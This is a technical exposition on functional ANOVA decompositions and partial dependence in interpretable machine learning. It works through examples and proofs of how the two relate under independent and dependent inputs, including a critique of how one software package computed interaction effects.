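Let f = x1·x2, with independent inputs that have means μ1 and μ2. Fixing x1 at v1 and averaging over x2 gives v1·μ2, and the recursion then gives

constant: μ1·μ2

main effect of x1: μ2·(x1 − μ1)

main effect of x2: μ1·(x2 − μ2)

interaction: (x1 − μ1)·(x2 − μ2)

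If the inputs have variances V1 and V2, the variances of the three non-constant components are μ2²·V1, μ1²·V2 and V1·V2.

Now suppose both inputs are yes/no variables that equal 1 with probability p, so their product is the AND function. Each input has mean p and variance p·(1 − p), and the share of the two main effects simplifies to 2p/(1 + p).

| Probability p | Constant | Slope of each main effect | Share of main effects | Share of interaction |
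|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 18% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 95% | 5% |

The model is the same in every row, and its four-corner sum is always 1. Someone studying it would be right to call it almost additive in a population with p = 0.9 and mostly an interaction in one with p = 0.1.

The shares of variance can change even when the formulas for the components do not. An input that is uniform between 0 and 1 has the same mean as a yes/no input with p = 0.5, so the four components of x1·x2 have the same formulas in both cases. But the uniform input has a smaller variance, so the main effects account for 86% of the total variance instead of 67%.

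### Effects belong to a model and a distribution

Borgonovo, Morris and Plischke (2017), in *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions*, examine what happens when analysts are unsure which distribution to use. One of their examples is the Ishigami function, a standard test case:

f = sin(x1)·(1 + b·x3⁴) + a·sin²(x2)

If the inputs are uniform between −π and π, sin(x1) averages zero, so x3 has no main effect and acts only through its interaction with x1. If the inputs are uniform between 0 and π, sin(x1) averages 2/π, so x3 has the main effect (2b/π)·(x3⁴ − π⁴/5).

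Such uncertainty is common in practice. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a count of nineteen distributions that researchers assigned to climate sensitivity within ten years. They also cite a test of the rice-growth model WARM in which uncertainty about the distributions changed which inputs were most important in 22% of cases.

Some conclusions carry over from one set of marginal distributions to another. If f rises with x1 whatever the values of the other inputs, the main effect of x1 rises under every set, because an average of rising curves also rises. If f is built from products of different inputs, such as x1·x2, any two sets with the same means give the same components.

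One can also average the components over several candidate distributions. The averaged components still add up to f, but they are generally no longer orthogonal. A mixture of distributions makes the inputs dependent, even if they are independent under each candidate. For example, if one candidate has high values of both inputs and another has low values of both, a high value of one input makes a high value of the other more likely.

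### Comparing two populations

The dependence on a distribution is a problem when comparing populations. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues, April 2025) considers a job-training programme whose graduates earn more in one city than in another. Either the graduates differ, or the two cities pay similar graduates differently. Economists separate these explanations with the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which assumes that the outcome is a linear function of the inputs.

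A natural way to drop this assumption is to use functional ANOVA components in place of the linear terms. Each city has an outcome function, which gives the average outcome for any values of the inputs, and we decompose it under that city's own input distribution. For cities H and K, the part of the gap that set u attributes to the outcome function is

E_H[g_u of city K] − E_H[g_u of city H]

If the cities have the same outcome function, each of these terms should be zero, but Quintero and colleagues show that they can be nonzero. Suppose the outcome is x1 + x2 in both cities and the inputs are independent. Both inputs average 0 in city H, while in city K x1 averages 3 and x2 averages 0. The average outcome is 3 higher in K, entirely because of the different values of x1. But the main effect of x1 is x1 in city H and x1 − 3 in city K, so the formula attributes −3 to a difference in outcome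 functions, even though the functions are the same.

The constant offsets this. It is 0 in city H and 3 in city K, so it contributes +3, and the total attributed to the outcome function is zero. The terms always cancel when the outcome functions are identical, because the components add up to the same f in both cities. The total is therefore correct, but the error affects anyone who interprets the terms for individual inputs.

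Quintero and colleagues prove that the term for u is zero only if the component computed for city K also averages zero in city H. If the outcome function is a sum of single-input functions and the inputs are independent, each of those functions must have the same average in both cities, which is unlikely for real populations. They also prove that there is no error for any outcome function only if the two cities have identical input distributions. These results do not show how often the error is large, and some outcome functions may have no error.

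Using one reference distribution for both cities solves the problem, because identical functions then have identical components. Quintero and colleagues give a fixed uniform distribution as an example, but warn that it can include inputs far from the training data, where a fitted model's predictions may be meaningless. Using the marginals of the two cities' pooled data would also work. That would keep each input within its observed range, although it could still combine values that never occur together.

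### Exact computation in a boosted model

For most models, computing a main effect under Q means averaging over all the other inputs at once. Cheon, Joo and Lee (November 2026), in *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions*, present a model called MJBoost that avoids this. Gradient boosting builds a model in rounds, each of which adds a small model fitted to the remaining errors. In MJBoost the small model is a unit of the form

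h(x) = R(c1(x1) + c2(x2) + c3(x3))

with as many inputs as needed. The inner curves c1, c2 and c3 transform one input each, and the outer curve R transforms their sum. If R is a straight line, the unit is additive. If R bends, the inputs can interact. The product x1·x2, for example, takes two units, because it equals ¼·[(x1 + x2)² − (x1 − x2)²].

The components of a sum of units are the sums of the units' components, so it is enough to decompose one unit. To find the main effect of x1, we fix x1 and average over the other inputs. These affect the unit only through a single number, T = c2(X2) + c3(X3), so

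A_1(v1) = E_Q[R(c1(v1) + T)]

is a one-dimensional average, however many inputs the unit has. A pair interaction works in the same way, with two inner curves fixed and the rest in T.

It remains to find the distribution of T. Under Q its terms are independent, so their distributions combine by convolution, which computes the probability of each possible sum from the probabilities of the separate terms. Suppose that h = (x1 + x2 + x3)² and that the inputs are independent yes/no variables with probability 0.5. Then T = X2 + X3 is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. This gives

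A_1(0) = ¼·0 + ½·1 + ¼·4 = 1.5

A_1(1) = ¼·1 + ½·4 + ¼·9 = 4.5

The overall average is 3, so the main effect of x1 is −1.5 when x1 = 0 and +1.5 when x1 = 1. With ten such inputs, the nine other than x1 have 512 combinations of values, but T takes only ten values.

Cheon and colleagues take each marginal distribution from the training data. They use an input's distinct values and their frequencies, or 2,000 equally weighted quantiles if it has more than 2,000 distinct values. They place the values of the inner curves on a grid of 2,048 steps and convolve them. Only the grid introduces approximation error, which shrinks with the square of the step size. They compute the constant, main effects and pair interactions this way and group all higher-order interactions into a remainder. On the test data, the parts add up to the prediction to within 4 × 10⁻⁷.

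To check the method, they fitted MJBoost to artificial functions with known variance shares. For a product of k independent factors that all have mean μ and variance V, the interactions of order j have a total variance of

(number of ways to choose j of the k factors)·V^j·μ^(2(k − j))

With six yes/no inputs, the main effects would account for 76% of the variance at p = 0.9 but only 10% at p = 0.5. The products in the test used inputs with mean zero, so all of their variance belongs to the highest-order interaction. For products of up to four inputs, and for exponential and sine functions of up to six, the fitted shares were within 0.04 of the true ones. For a product of six inputs, the fitted model assigned only 82% of the variance to interactions of order three or higher. This happened because the model failed to learn the function, not because the decomposition was wrong. The model's typical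 error was 0.82 times the standard deviation of the target.

Across 35 benchmark datasets, the main effects and pair interactions together reproduced a median of 99.2% of the variance of the model's predictions, but removing the remainder raised the prediction error by a median of 4.1%. When a model is very accurate, even a component with a small share of the variance can be large compared with the model's error. In some cases the increase was far larger. For a model of the noise from aircraft wing sections, the main effects and pairs explained 84% of the variance, and removing the remainder raised the test error from 1.10 to 3.41 decibels.

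These benchmark figures also show the limits of assuming independence. Cheon and colleagues compute the components under Q but measure their variances on real test cases, whose inputs are dependent. The components can then be correlated, so their variance shares need not add up to 1.

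## Why the two agree when inputs are independent

In *PDD-SHAP*, Gevaert and Saeys write that the functional ANOVA with general marginals "corresponds to the Partial Dependence plot for univariate and bivariate effects". It is easy to misread "corresponds to" as "equals". When the inputs are independent, the exact relations for any two inputs j and k are

PD_j = g_∅ + g_j

PD_jk = g_∅ + g_j + g_k + g_jk

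The one-variable partial dependence curve is the main effect plus the average prediction, so both have the same shape. The two-variable surface is the sum of the average prediction, the two main effects and the interaction, so its shape may be very different from the interaction's.

### Averaging the decomposition term by term

Suppose f has three independent inputs. Its decomposition has eight terms:

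f = g_∅ + g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_12 + g_13 + g_23 + g_123

To get PD_1 at the value v, fix x1 at v and average both sides over x2 and x3. Because these two inputs are independent, we can average over one and then the other, in either order. Each component averages to zero over any one of its own inputs, as the previous section proved. This settles every term:

- g_2, g_12, g_23 and g_123 involve x2, so they vanish when we average over x2.
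- g_3 and g_13 vanish when we average over x3.
- g_∅ and g_1(v) involve neither x2 nor x3, so they stay as they are.

The result is PD_1(v) = g_∅ + g_1(v). If we fix both x1 and x2, only the terms that involve x3 vanish, and the four terms of the two-variable formula remain.

The same argument works for any number of inputs. A component survives the averaging only if all of its inputs are fixed, so

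PD_u(v) = sum of g_s(v) over all sets s inside u, including u itself and the empty set

Gevaert and Saeys rely on this general rule later in their paper, although they state the correspondence only for one and two inputs. Bastian and Rabitz (2018), in *High Dimensional Model Representation as a Glass Box in Supervised Machine Learning*, state the one-variable case differently, first subtracting the average prediction from f so that the partial dependence curve equals the main effect exactly.

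### From partial dependence back to components

Solving these equations for the components gives

g_j = PD_j − PD_∅

g_jk = PD_jk − PD_j − PD_k + PD_∅

The last term of the second line is there because PD_j and PD_k each contain the constant. Subtracting both removes it twice, so we have to add it back once. For three inputs the pattern continues:

g_123 = PD_123 − PD_12 − PD_13 − PD_23 + PD_1 + PD_2 + PD_3 − PD_∅

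The general formula, known as inclusion–exclusion, is

g_u = sum of (−1)^(|u| − |s|)·PD_s over all sets s inside u

where |u| is the number of inputs in u. To check it, replace each PD_s with its sum of components and count how often a component g_t appears. If t is smaller than u, choose an input i that is in u but not in t. The sets s that contain t then come in pairs, one with i and one without, and the two members of a pair have opposite signs. All copies of g_t therefore cancel. Only g_u is left, and it appears once, in PD_u.

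Ferrere and colleagues give the same formula with conditional averages in place of partial dependence functions. The two are equal when the inputs are independent. They call the formula a Möbius transform and credit the result to Hoeffding and to a 1994 paper by Charles Stone.

When the inputs are dependent, the formula still produces partial dependence components m_u, but they need not equal the ANOVA components g_u.

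### A sloping surface is not an interaction

A two-variable surface can slope even when the two inputs don't interact, though people often take the slope as evidence that they do. Suppose two models predict house prices, in thousands of dollars, from size and location alone. Half of the houses are large, half are in the centre, and size and location are independent.

| House | Model A: prediction | Model A: interaction | Model B: prediction | Model B: interaction |
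|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, suburb | 200 | 0 | 200 | 10 |
| Small, centre | 260 | 0 | 260 | −10 |
| Large, suburb | 280 | 0 | 280 | −10 |
| Large, centre | 340 | 0 | 380 | 10 |

Both surfaces rise steeply with size and towards the centre. Model A's predictions average 310 for large houses, 300 for houses in the centre, and 270 for all houses. The interaction for a large house in the centre is therefore 340 − 310 − 300 + 270 = 0. It is also 0 for the other three kinds of house, so all the variation in model A's surface comes from the main effects.

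In model B the corresponding averages are 330, 320 and 280, so the interaction is 380 − 330 − 320 + 280 = 10. The predictions have a range of 180, but the interaction stays between −10 and 10. It is also nonzero for the three kinds of house on which the models agree, because raising one prediction changes all the averages.

A change in slope reveals an interaction. In model A, being in the centre adds 60 to the price of any house, while in model B it adds 60 to the price of a small house and 100 to that of a large one. If slices of the plotted surface at different values of one input are parallel, the pair interaction is zero. A plot of g_jk alone is easier to read, because large main effects can hide a small interaction in the full surface.

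Two inputs can interact even when their pair interaction is zero. *SAILS* (2026) defines two inputs as interacting if any component that contains both is nonzero. For example, if the function is x1·x2·x3 and the inputs are independent with mean zero, the surface for x1 and x2 is zero everywhere, but they still interact through g_123.

### A software package that left out the constant

mlr, a machine-learning package for the R language, used to compute ANOVA effects from partial dependence. Schiffner, Richter and colleagues (2016), in *mlr Tutorial*, explain that it took the two-variable function for a pair of inputs and subtracted the two one-variable functions. The source code, *Generate partial dependence*, does exactly this and never adds the constant back. The result is

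PD_jk − PD_j − PD_k = g_jk − g_∅

so every value is too low by the average prediction. For a large house in the centre, model B would get 380 − 330 − 320 = −270 instead of 10.

The tutorial's output shows the effect in a model of Boston-area house prices, also in thousands of dollars. The first six values printed for the pair of crime rate and share of lower-status residents range from −22.7 to −28.3. The predicted prices are mostly around 20 to 25, so a reader who mistook the printed values for interactions would think the combination lowers a house's price by about its entire value.

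A missing constant doesn't change the shape of the surface, but the code has a more serious error with three inputs. It subtracts each one-variable function twice and never subtracts the two-variable functions. The result combines the three-way interaction with all three pair interactions and the main effects with their signs reversed. A later version of the tutorial page, mlr's *partial dependence*, briefly mentions the function but no longer explains it.

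### The best additive approximation

Readers of partial dependence plots usually look at one curve per input and combine them in their heads. In September 2026, Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turned this habit into a way of scoring explanations: rebuild the model's predictions from the explanation and measure how close they come. For partial dependence, this means reading each curve at the input's value and adding up the results:

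f_add(x) = PD_∅ + [PD_1(x1) − PD_∅] + … + [PD_d(xd) − PD_∅]

If the inputs are independent and f has finite variance, no sum of one-input curves, whatever their shape, has a smaller mean squared difference from f than the additive function built from the partial dependence curves.

Selbæk and Hammer present the theorem as a known fact about the functional ANOVA and claim that only the results they derive from it are new. For example, the formula for the closest additive function also appears in *Mean dimension of radial basis functions* (2023).

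**Proof.** Let a be any additive function, and split its error into two parts:

f − a = (f − f_add) + (f_add − a)

By the correspondence, f_add is the constant plus the main effects, so the first part consists entirely of interactions. The second part is additive, and interactions are orthogonal to every additive function, as the previous section showed. When we square the error and average, the cross term therefore disappears:

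E_P[(f − a)²] = E_P[(f − f_add)²] + E_P[(f_add − a)²]

Only the last term depends on a. It cannot be negative, and it is zero when a is f_add, so f_add has the smallest error.

This is Pythagoras' theorem with mean squares in place of squared lengths. The shortest path from a point to a plane is the perpendicular. In the same way, f_add is the orthogonal projection of f onto the set of additive functions, so it is the additive function closest to f.

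The house prices give a numerical check. Model A is additive and matches model B on three of the four kinds of house, but it is off by 40 on the fourth, so its mean squared error is 1,600/4 = 400. The curves of model B give f_add values of 190, 270, 290 and 370. Each is off by 10, so the mean squared error of f_add is only 100. The mean squared difference between f_add and model A is 300, and 100 + 300 = 400, as the proof requires.

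Similar results hold for larger groups of inputs. The appendix of *Generalized Entropy Power Inequalities and Monotonicity Properties of Information* notes that the components for all subsets of a set u add up to the best approximation of f by any function of the inputs in u. This sum is PD_u, by the correspondence. A two-variable surface is therefore the best guess at the prediction when only those two inputs are known.

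*Variance-based sensitivity analysis for stochastic chemical kinetics* (2013) covers approximations that combine several groups. With three inputs, for instance, the best approximation without a three-way interaction is

PD_12 + PD_13 + PD_23 − PD_1 − PD_2 − PD_3 + PD_∅

### Why rescaling the curves cannot help

One might hope to improve f_add by giving some curves more weight than others. Write α_j for the weight on the centred curve PD_j − PD_∅. Whatever the weights, the weighted sum is still an additive function, so by the theorem it cannot have a smaller error than f_add, in which every weight is 1. The proof also gives the cost of other weights:

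additional error = (1 − α_1)²·Var(PD_1) + … + (1 − α_d)²·Var(PD_d)

In model B, the curve for size has a variance of 2,500. Halving this curve would add 625 to the mean squared error of 100. The weight on a flat curve doesn't affect the error, because the curve's variance is zero.

Selbæk and Hammer use this corollary to test for dependence among the inputs. They choose the weights by least squares on the training data, then check on new data whether the weighted sum reproduces f better than f_add does. With independent inputs, the improvement should approach zero as the samples grow, so a clear improvement suggests dependence. They warn that noisy curves and coarse grids can also produce an improvement, and that the improvement tends to be negative in small samples, so the test must be calibrated for each type of model.

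However, finding no improvement is only weak evidence that the inputs are independent. If f is additive, the curves recover its terms exactly even when the inputs are strongly dependent, so weights of 1 already fit perfectly. The test can detect dependence only where it affects how well the curves add up to f.

### What the curves leave out

The theorem also gives a meaning to the error that remains. Selbæk and Hammer define the additive share of the variance as

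R²_add = 1 − E_P[(f − f_add)²] / Var_P(f)

The difference f − f_add is the sum of all interactions, so 1 − R²_add is the share of the variance due to interactions. R²_add is the sum of the Sobol′ shares of the main effects. For model B, interactions account for 100/4,200 of the variance, or about 2.4%. No additive explanation could capture this share, so missing it is not a flaw specific to partial dependence.

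Interactions can hold a large share of the variance even when every partial dependence curve looks simple. Take a product of ten independent inputs with the same mean and standard deviation. According to a formula derived by Bastian and Rabitz, the main effects hold 75% of the variance if the standard deviation is a quarter of the mean, 30% if it is half the mean, and 1% if the two are equal. In all three cases the partial dependence curves are ten identical straight lines, so a reader can't tell from the plots whether they describe most of the model's variation or almost none of it. In the extreme case the curves are completely flat, as in Selbæk and Hammer's function x1·x2 + x3·x4 + 0.8·x5·x6, whose inputs are independent and average zero.

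They also argue that explaining a complex model through one-input curves loses the same information as fitting an additive model to the data. This is true if f is the true average outcome for every combination of inputs, because the best additive approximation to f is then also the best additive predictor of the outcome. A real fitted model has errors. An additive model fitted directly to the outcomes need not repeat them, so it may predict better or worse than f_add.

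### What each assumption is for

The results in this section rest on independence, finite variance and exact averages, but not every step needs all three.

The proof of the correspondence averages over the complement one input at a time, which requires the inputs in the complement to be independent of each other. They need not be independent of the inputs in u, because partial dependence uses the complement's marginal distribution at every value of those inputs. The theorem about additive approximations requires more because it concerns error over the real population. The components must be orthogonal under P, which can fail if any of the inputs are dependent, as with the coded height and weight described earlier.

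The correspondence only requires the averages to exist, but the theorem requires finite variance because it compares mean squared errors. The additive share also requires it, because it divides by the variance. Tree models and predicted probabilities always have finite variance because their predictions are bounded. A linear model may not if an input has extreme enough outliers.

The equalities hold exactly only when the averages are exact, and a finite sample gives only approximations. For example, suppose f = x1·x2 and the sample has four rows, (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 0). The inputs are dependent in this sample, even if they are independent in the population. The average prediction is 0 and the curve for x1 is 0.25·x1, so the estimated main effect averages 0.125 over the rows instead of zero. Averaging the predictions over all 16 pairings of an x1 value with an x2 value would remove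 the discrepancy. According to *Interaction Decomposition of prediction function* (2024), published methods also estimate the ANOVA and partial dependence in different ways, so their results can differ on real data even where they coincide in theory.

The agreement also requires the average to be a mean. Schiffner and colleagues illustrate mlr's ANOVA function with medians, but the proof uses the fact that the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, which does not hold for medians. For example, if x2 is 0, 0 or 3 with equal probability, the mean of x1·x2 at a fixed x1 is x1, while the median is 0. A median curve would be flat and hide the main effect of x1.

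## What partial dependence equals when inputs are dependent

When the inputs are independent, PD_u is the sum of the ANOVA components g_s over all subsets s of u. When the inputs are dependent, the two can differ, and the formula below gives the exact difference. The functions PD_u still decompose f into a constant, main effects and interactions, however strong the dependence is, but the resulting partial dependence components m_u lack some useful properties of the g_u.

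### The exact difference from the ANOVA components

We decompose f into components g_s under Q, the product of the marginals. To get PD_u(v), we fix the inputs in u at v and average each g_s over the joint distribution of the other inputs under P. The result for each g_s depends on how many of its inputs lie outside u.

- If there are none, there is nothing to average over, and g_s(v) stays.
- If there is exactly one, only the marginal distribution of that input matters. P and Q have the same marginals, and under Q a component averages to zero over any of its inputs, so g_s vanishes.
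- If there are two or more, the average depends on their joint distribution. It is zero under Q but can be nonzero under P.

Adding up what remains gives

PD_u(v) = (sum of g_s(v) over all sets s inside u) + (sum of E_P[g_s(v, W)] over all sets s with at least two inputs outside u)

The first sum is the average of f under Q, so the second sum is the whole difference between partial dependence and the ANOVA.

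The formula does not involve dependence between the plotted inputs and the complement, because the plotted inputs are fixed. Dependence between inputs in the complement matters only if they appear together in a component, so even a strong correlation between two inputs that never interact has no effect on any partial dependence function.

The difference is also small if either the interaction or the dependence is weak. For a pair of inputs outside u, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

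|E_P[g_12]| ≤ (standard deviation of g_12 under Q) × (root mean square of P/Q − 1 under Q)

where P/Q is the ratio of a combination's shares in the two distributions. In the height and weight example, this ratio is 1.6 for the two common combinations and 0.4 for the two rare ones, so the last factor is 0.6. The model x1·x2 + x3 reaches this limit: its interaction has standard deviation 1, and the partial dependence curve for age was exactly 0.6 higher than the curve under Q. For two Gaussian (normally distributed) inputs with correlation ρ, the factor is |ρ|/√(1 − ρ²), which is about 0.1 for a correlation of 0.1 and 0.58 for a correlation of 0.5.

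### When the curve is right, or right except for its height

If f has only two inputs, the complement of either one contains a single input. No component can then have two inputs outside u, so

PD_1 = g_∅ + g_1

under any dependence. In the four-row dataset, where x2 always equals x1, the curve 1.5·x1 is also the curve under Q. The average prediction is different, because it averages over both inputs. It equals g_∅ + E_P[g_12], which is 3.5 in the four rows, compared with 2.25 for g_∅.

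Now suppose that f has any number of inputs but no interaction of more than two. The only components with two inputs outside {j} are then the pair interactions between other inputs. These do not involve x_j, so their averages are constants:

PD_j(v) = g_∅ + g_j(v) + (sum of E_P[g_kl] over all pairs k, l that exclude j)

The curve has the right shape and only its height can be wrong, as is also true of two-variable surfaces. This case covers boosted models with trees of depth 2. Such a tree can split on three different inputs, but each path to a leaf tests at most two of them, so the tree is a sum of terms with at most two inputs each. The error in height can differ between inputs because each curve leaves out different pairs, but people usually read these plots for their shape.

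An interaction of three inputs can change the shape of the partial dependence curve for x1. The formula adds to the curve the average of g_123 over x2 and x3 with x1 fixed, and this average can vary with x1.

### A slope that the ANOVA does not have

The product f = x1·x2·x3 shows how this happens. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlations ρ12, ρ13 and ρ23. Under Q, averaging over any one input gives zero, so the whole function is a three-way interaction.

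Under P, averaging over X2 and X3 with x1 fixed gives x1·E_P[X2·X3], so PD_1 = ρ23·x1. Fixing both x1 and x2 gives x1·x2·E_P[X3], which is zero. The overall average prediction is also zero, because reversing the signs of all three mean-zero Gaussian inputs leaves their joint distribution unchanged but reverses the sign of their product. Inclusion–exclusion then gives the components in the last column.

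| Inputs | g_u | PD_u | m_u |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 0 | ρ23·x1 | ρ23·x1 |
| x1 and x2 | 0 | 0 | −ρ23·x1 − ρ13·x2 |
| All three | x1·x2·x3 | x1·x2·x3 | x1·x2·x3 + ρ23·x1 + ρ13·x2 + ρ12·x3 |

If ρ23 is 0.5, the partial dependence curve for x1 has slope 0.5, while the ANOVA main effect is zero. Both are correct for the population they describe. Raising x1 by 1 raises a case's prediction by x2·x3, which averages 0.5 in the real population, where x2 and x3 tend to have the same sign, and 0 in a population where they are unrelated. Someone who wants to know what would happen if everyone's x1 rose and nothing else changed should use the partial dependence curve.

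The pair component m_12 is harder to defend. The surface PD_12 is flat, in agreement with the ANOVA, but subtracting two sloping curves from it leaves a tilted plane. This "interaction" is a function of x1 plus a function of x2, so its four-corner sum is zero. A plot of m_12, like a plot of the full surface, should therefore be judged by whether its slices are parallel, because a slope alone can come from a correlation with the third input.

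### The decomposition that partial dependence always defines

Inclusion–exclusion is arithmetic, so it works for any input distribution. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the average prediction is 5 and the prediction for a single case is 12. The partial dependence is 10 at the case's value of x1 and 3 at its value of x2. The constant is therefore 5, and the main effects are 10 − 5 = 5 and 3 − 5 = −2. Without an interaction the prediction would be 5 + 5 − 2 = 8, so the interaction is 12 − 8 = 4.

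The m_u can also be characterised by a condition, as the g_u can by their zero averages. Hiabu and colleagues call theirs *marginal identification*. It requires that for every non-empty set s of inputs,

sum of E_P[m_t(w, X_s)] over all sets t that share an input with s = 0

Here X_s stands for the inputs in s, drawn from their joint distribution, and w contains the values of all other inputs. The components that involve at least one input in s must sum to zero when averaged over X_s, whatever values the other inputs have.

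Hiabu and colleagues prove that for any f, exactly one set of components adds up to f and satisfies this condition, and that these components are the m_u. A short proof starts by choosing s to be the complement of u. Averaging f over s then removes every component that shares an input with s and leaves the components inside u unchanged. But averaging f over the complement of u is how we defined PD_u, so the condition says that

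PD_u = sum of m_t over all sets t inside u, including u itself and the empty set

If u contains every input, PD_u is f, so the components add up to f. We can solve the equations for the components one at a time, starting with the smallest sets. The empty set gives m_∅ = PD_∅, each single input gives m_j = PD_j − m_∅, and each later equation contains only one unknown component. The equations therefore have exactly one solution, even when the inputs are dependent.

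The same equation links PD_u to the g_u when the inputs are independent. With the m_u in place of the g_u, it holds under any dependence. Liu and colleagues use it directly as their condition.

The ANOVA condition is stricter because it requires each component to average to zero over each of its inputs, while marginal identification only requires certain sums of components to average to zero. If the inputs are independent, the g_u satisfy both conditions. The solution is unique, so m_u = g_u.

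### An example with two inputs

Hiabu and colleagues illustrate the theorem with f = x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, where the inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Fixing x1 and averaging over x2 gives PD_1 = x1, and likewise PD_2 = x2. The average prediction is 2ρ. The table lists the components and their values at x1 = 1, x2 = −0.7 and ρ = 0.3.

| Term | g_u | m_u | Value of g_u | Value of m_u |
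|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 2ρ | 0 | 0.6 |
| Main effect of x1 | x1 | x1 − 2ρ | 1 | 0.4 |
| Main effect of x2 | x2 | x2 − 2ρ | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| Pair interaction | 2·x1·x2 | 2·x1·x2 + 2ρ | −1.4 | −0.8 |
| Sum | f | f | −1.1 | −1.1 |

With only two inputs, the correlation can affect only the constants. Marginal identification holds because these constants cancel. The main effect of x1 averages to −2ρ over x1, and the interaction averages to +2ρ for every value of x2.

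Fumagalli and colleagues, who call the same components "marginal fANOVA", give a more general formula for two Gaussian inputs. If f contains the product term β·x1·x2, dependence lowers each main effect by β times the covariance of the inputs.

These constants can make a main effect look more important than it is. Liu and colleagues consider x1 + 2·x1·x2, again with means of zero. The partial dependence curve for x2 is flat at zero, but the average prediction is twice the covariance, so the main effect m_2 is minus twice the covariance at every value of x2. With a covariance of 0.3, m_2 is −0.6. Only differences between the values of a main effect show what the input does.

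### The ANOVA recursion without independence

The recursion in *PDD-SHAP* leads to the same components. It defines each component as

f_u = average over the complement of (f − sum of f_s over all smaller sets s inside u)

Suppose we drop the paper's assumption of independent inputs and average over the complement's joint distribution. The functions f_s do not involve the complement, so the averaging leaves them unchanged:

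f_u = PD_u − (sum of f_s over all smaller sets s inside u)

This is the recursion for m_u. The components therefore add up to f whether or not the inputs are independent. Only splitting the variance requires independence. To estimate each average, the paper's algorithm takes the values of the whole complement from one row of data at a time, so with dependent inputs it estimates the m_u and not the components under Q.

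Averaging is linear, so each component of a sum of functions is the sum of the corresponding components of those functions. Hiabu and colleagues use this to decompose tree models one tree at a time. Suppose a model adds two trees, one that uses inputs 1 and 2 and one that uses inputs 3, 4 and 5. Decomposing the whole model as a function of five inputs takes 31 averages, while decomposing the trees separately gives the same result with 3 + 7 = 10. For models that are not sums of such small pieces, the full decomposition is infeasible when there are many inputs.

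### Interactions that f does not contain

Each m_u is zero whenever we can write f without an interaction among all the inputs in u. In that case, f is a sum of terms that each omit at least one input in u. For any one term, let k be an input in u that it omits. The sets in the inclusion–exclusion formula for m_u form pairs that differ only in k. Fixing x_k does not change the average of a term that does not involve it, so the term's contributions from each pair cancel, and the term adds nothing to m_u.

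For example, the components m_12, m_13 and m_123 of x1 + x2·x3 are zero however the inputs depend on each other. The tilted plane in the three-input example is consistent with this, because x1·x2·x3 has a term containing both x1 and x2.

Gevaert and Saeys call this property minimality. When one can average out the inputs one at a time, as under Q, minimality follows from a theorem by Kuo and colleagues (2010). The theorem does not cover partial dependence, because partial dependence averages out groups of dependent inputs together, and Gevaert and Saeys prove a more general result. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) also describes the decomposition as unique and minimal, and uses it to explain models that predict the time until an event.

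The components can reveal effects that the one-variable curves average out. Hiabu's *Lecture 10* gives a motor insurance example with simulated data, in which owning a sports car raises claim frequency by 30% for drivers aged 18 to 34 and lowers it by 30% for those aged 45 to 64. In the partial dependence plot, sports cars appear to make no difference. In the components of a boosted tree model, the main effect of a sports car is only about 0.004 in size, but the interaction between sports car and age reaches 0.068 among the cases listed.

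Hiabu and colleagues find a similar pattern in a model of bicycle rentals. Whether a day is a working day has no main effect, but it interacts strongly with the hour. On working days, people rent more bicycles in the morning and fewer at night and around noon. A three-way component shows that the interaction between hour and temperature is stronger on non-working days.

Hiabu objects to using the components under Q because Q treats the inputs as independent. This objection is not quite fair, since one can choose Q as a reference population without believing that it describes the data. But the m_u stay closer to the data because they keep the dependence among the inputs in the complement of u.

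### What dependence takes away

Main effects no longer need to average to zero. In the four-row dataset, the partial dependence curve averages 2.25 over the rows, while the predictions average 3.5. The main effect m_1 = 1.5·x1 − 3.5 therefore averages −1.25. It is −0.5 at x1 = 2, although 2 is above the average of x1 and the curve slopes upwards. The sign of an uncentred main effect can thus be misleading about whether a value raises or lowers the prediction relative to a typical value. Subtracting the main effect's average corrects this.

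Centring does not restore the variance decomposition. Fumagalli and colleagues point out that the components are not orthogonal when the inputs are dependent, so their variances do not add up to the variance of f. For example, if f is x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2 and the inputs are Gaussian with correlation ρ, each main effect has variance 1 and the interaction has variance 4·(1 + ρ²). These variances add up to 6.36 whether ρ is 0.3 or −0.3, but the variance of f is 6.96 when ρ is 0.3 and 5.76 when ρ is −0.3. The difference is 2ρ, which is twice the covariance between the main effects.

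This results from the dependence between inputs, not from a weakness specific to partial dependence. In this example the g_u differ from the m_u only by constants, so each g_u has the same variance under P as the corresponding m_u. The variances of the g_u do add up under Q, to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, but that is the variance f would have if the inputs were independent.

The m_u can be much worse with a three-way interaction. In the example f = x1·x2·x3, if all three correlations are 0.5, the variance of f is 3.5.

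| Components | Variance of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Three main effects | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Three pair interactions | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Three-way interaction | 8 | 8 |
| All seven | | 11 |

The three-way component alone has more than twice the variance of f. It includes the extra terms ρ23·x1 + ρ13·x2 + ρ12·x3, which cancel the slopes in the pair components. Dividing the component variances by the variance of f gives shares that add up to 314%, so these shares cannot measure importance.

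### Is this an interaction decomposition?

Iwasawa and Matsumori (2024), in *Interaction Decomposition of a Prediction Function*, argue that partial dependence does not properly separate main effects from interactions. They list six requirements for an "interaction decomposition". Below, "extracting an effect from a function" means decomposing the function and keeping the component for that effect's inputs.

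| Requirement | Meaning | Do the m_u meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiasedness | Every component except the constant averages to zero | Only after centring |
| Relevance | If f has no interaction among the inputs in u, the component for u is zero | Yes |
| Lean decomposability | If f depends only on the inputs in u, the components inside u add up to f | Yes |
| Idempotence | Extracting the effect of u from its own component returns the same component | No |
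| Operational orthogonality | Extracting any other effect from that component returns zero | No |
| Consistency with partial dependence | If the inputs are independent, the components inside u add up to PD_u | Yes |

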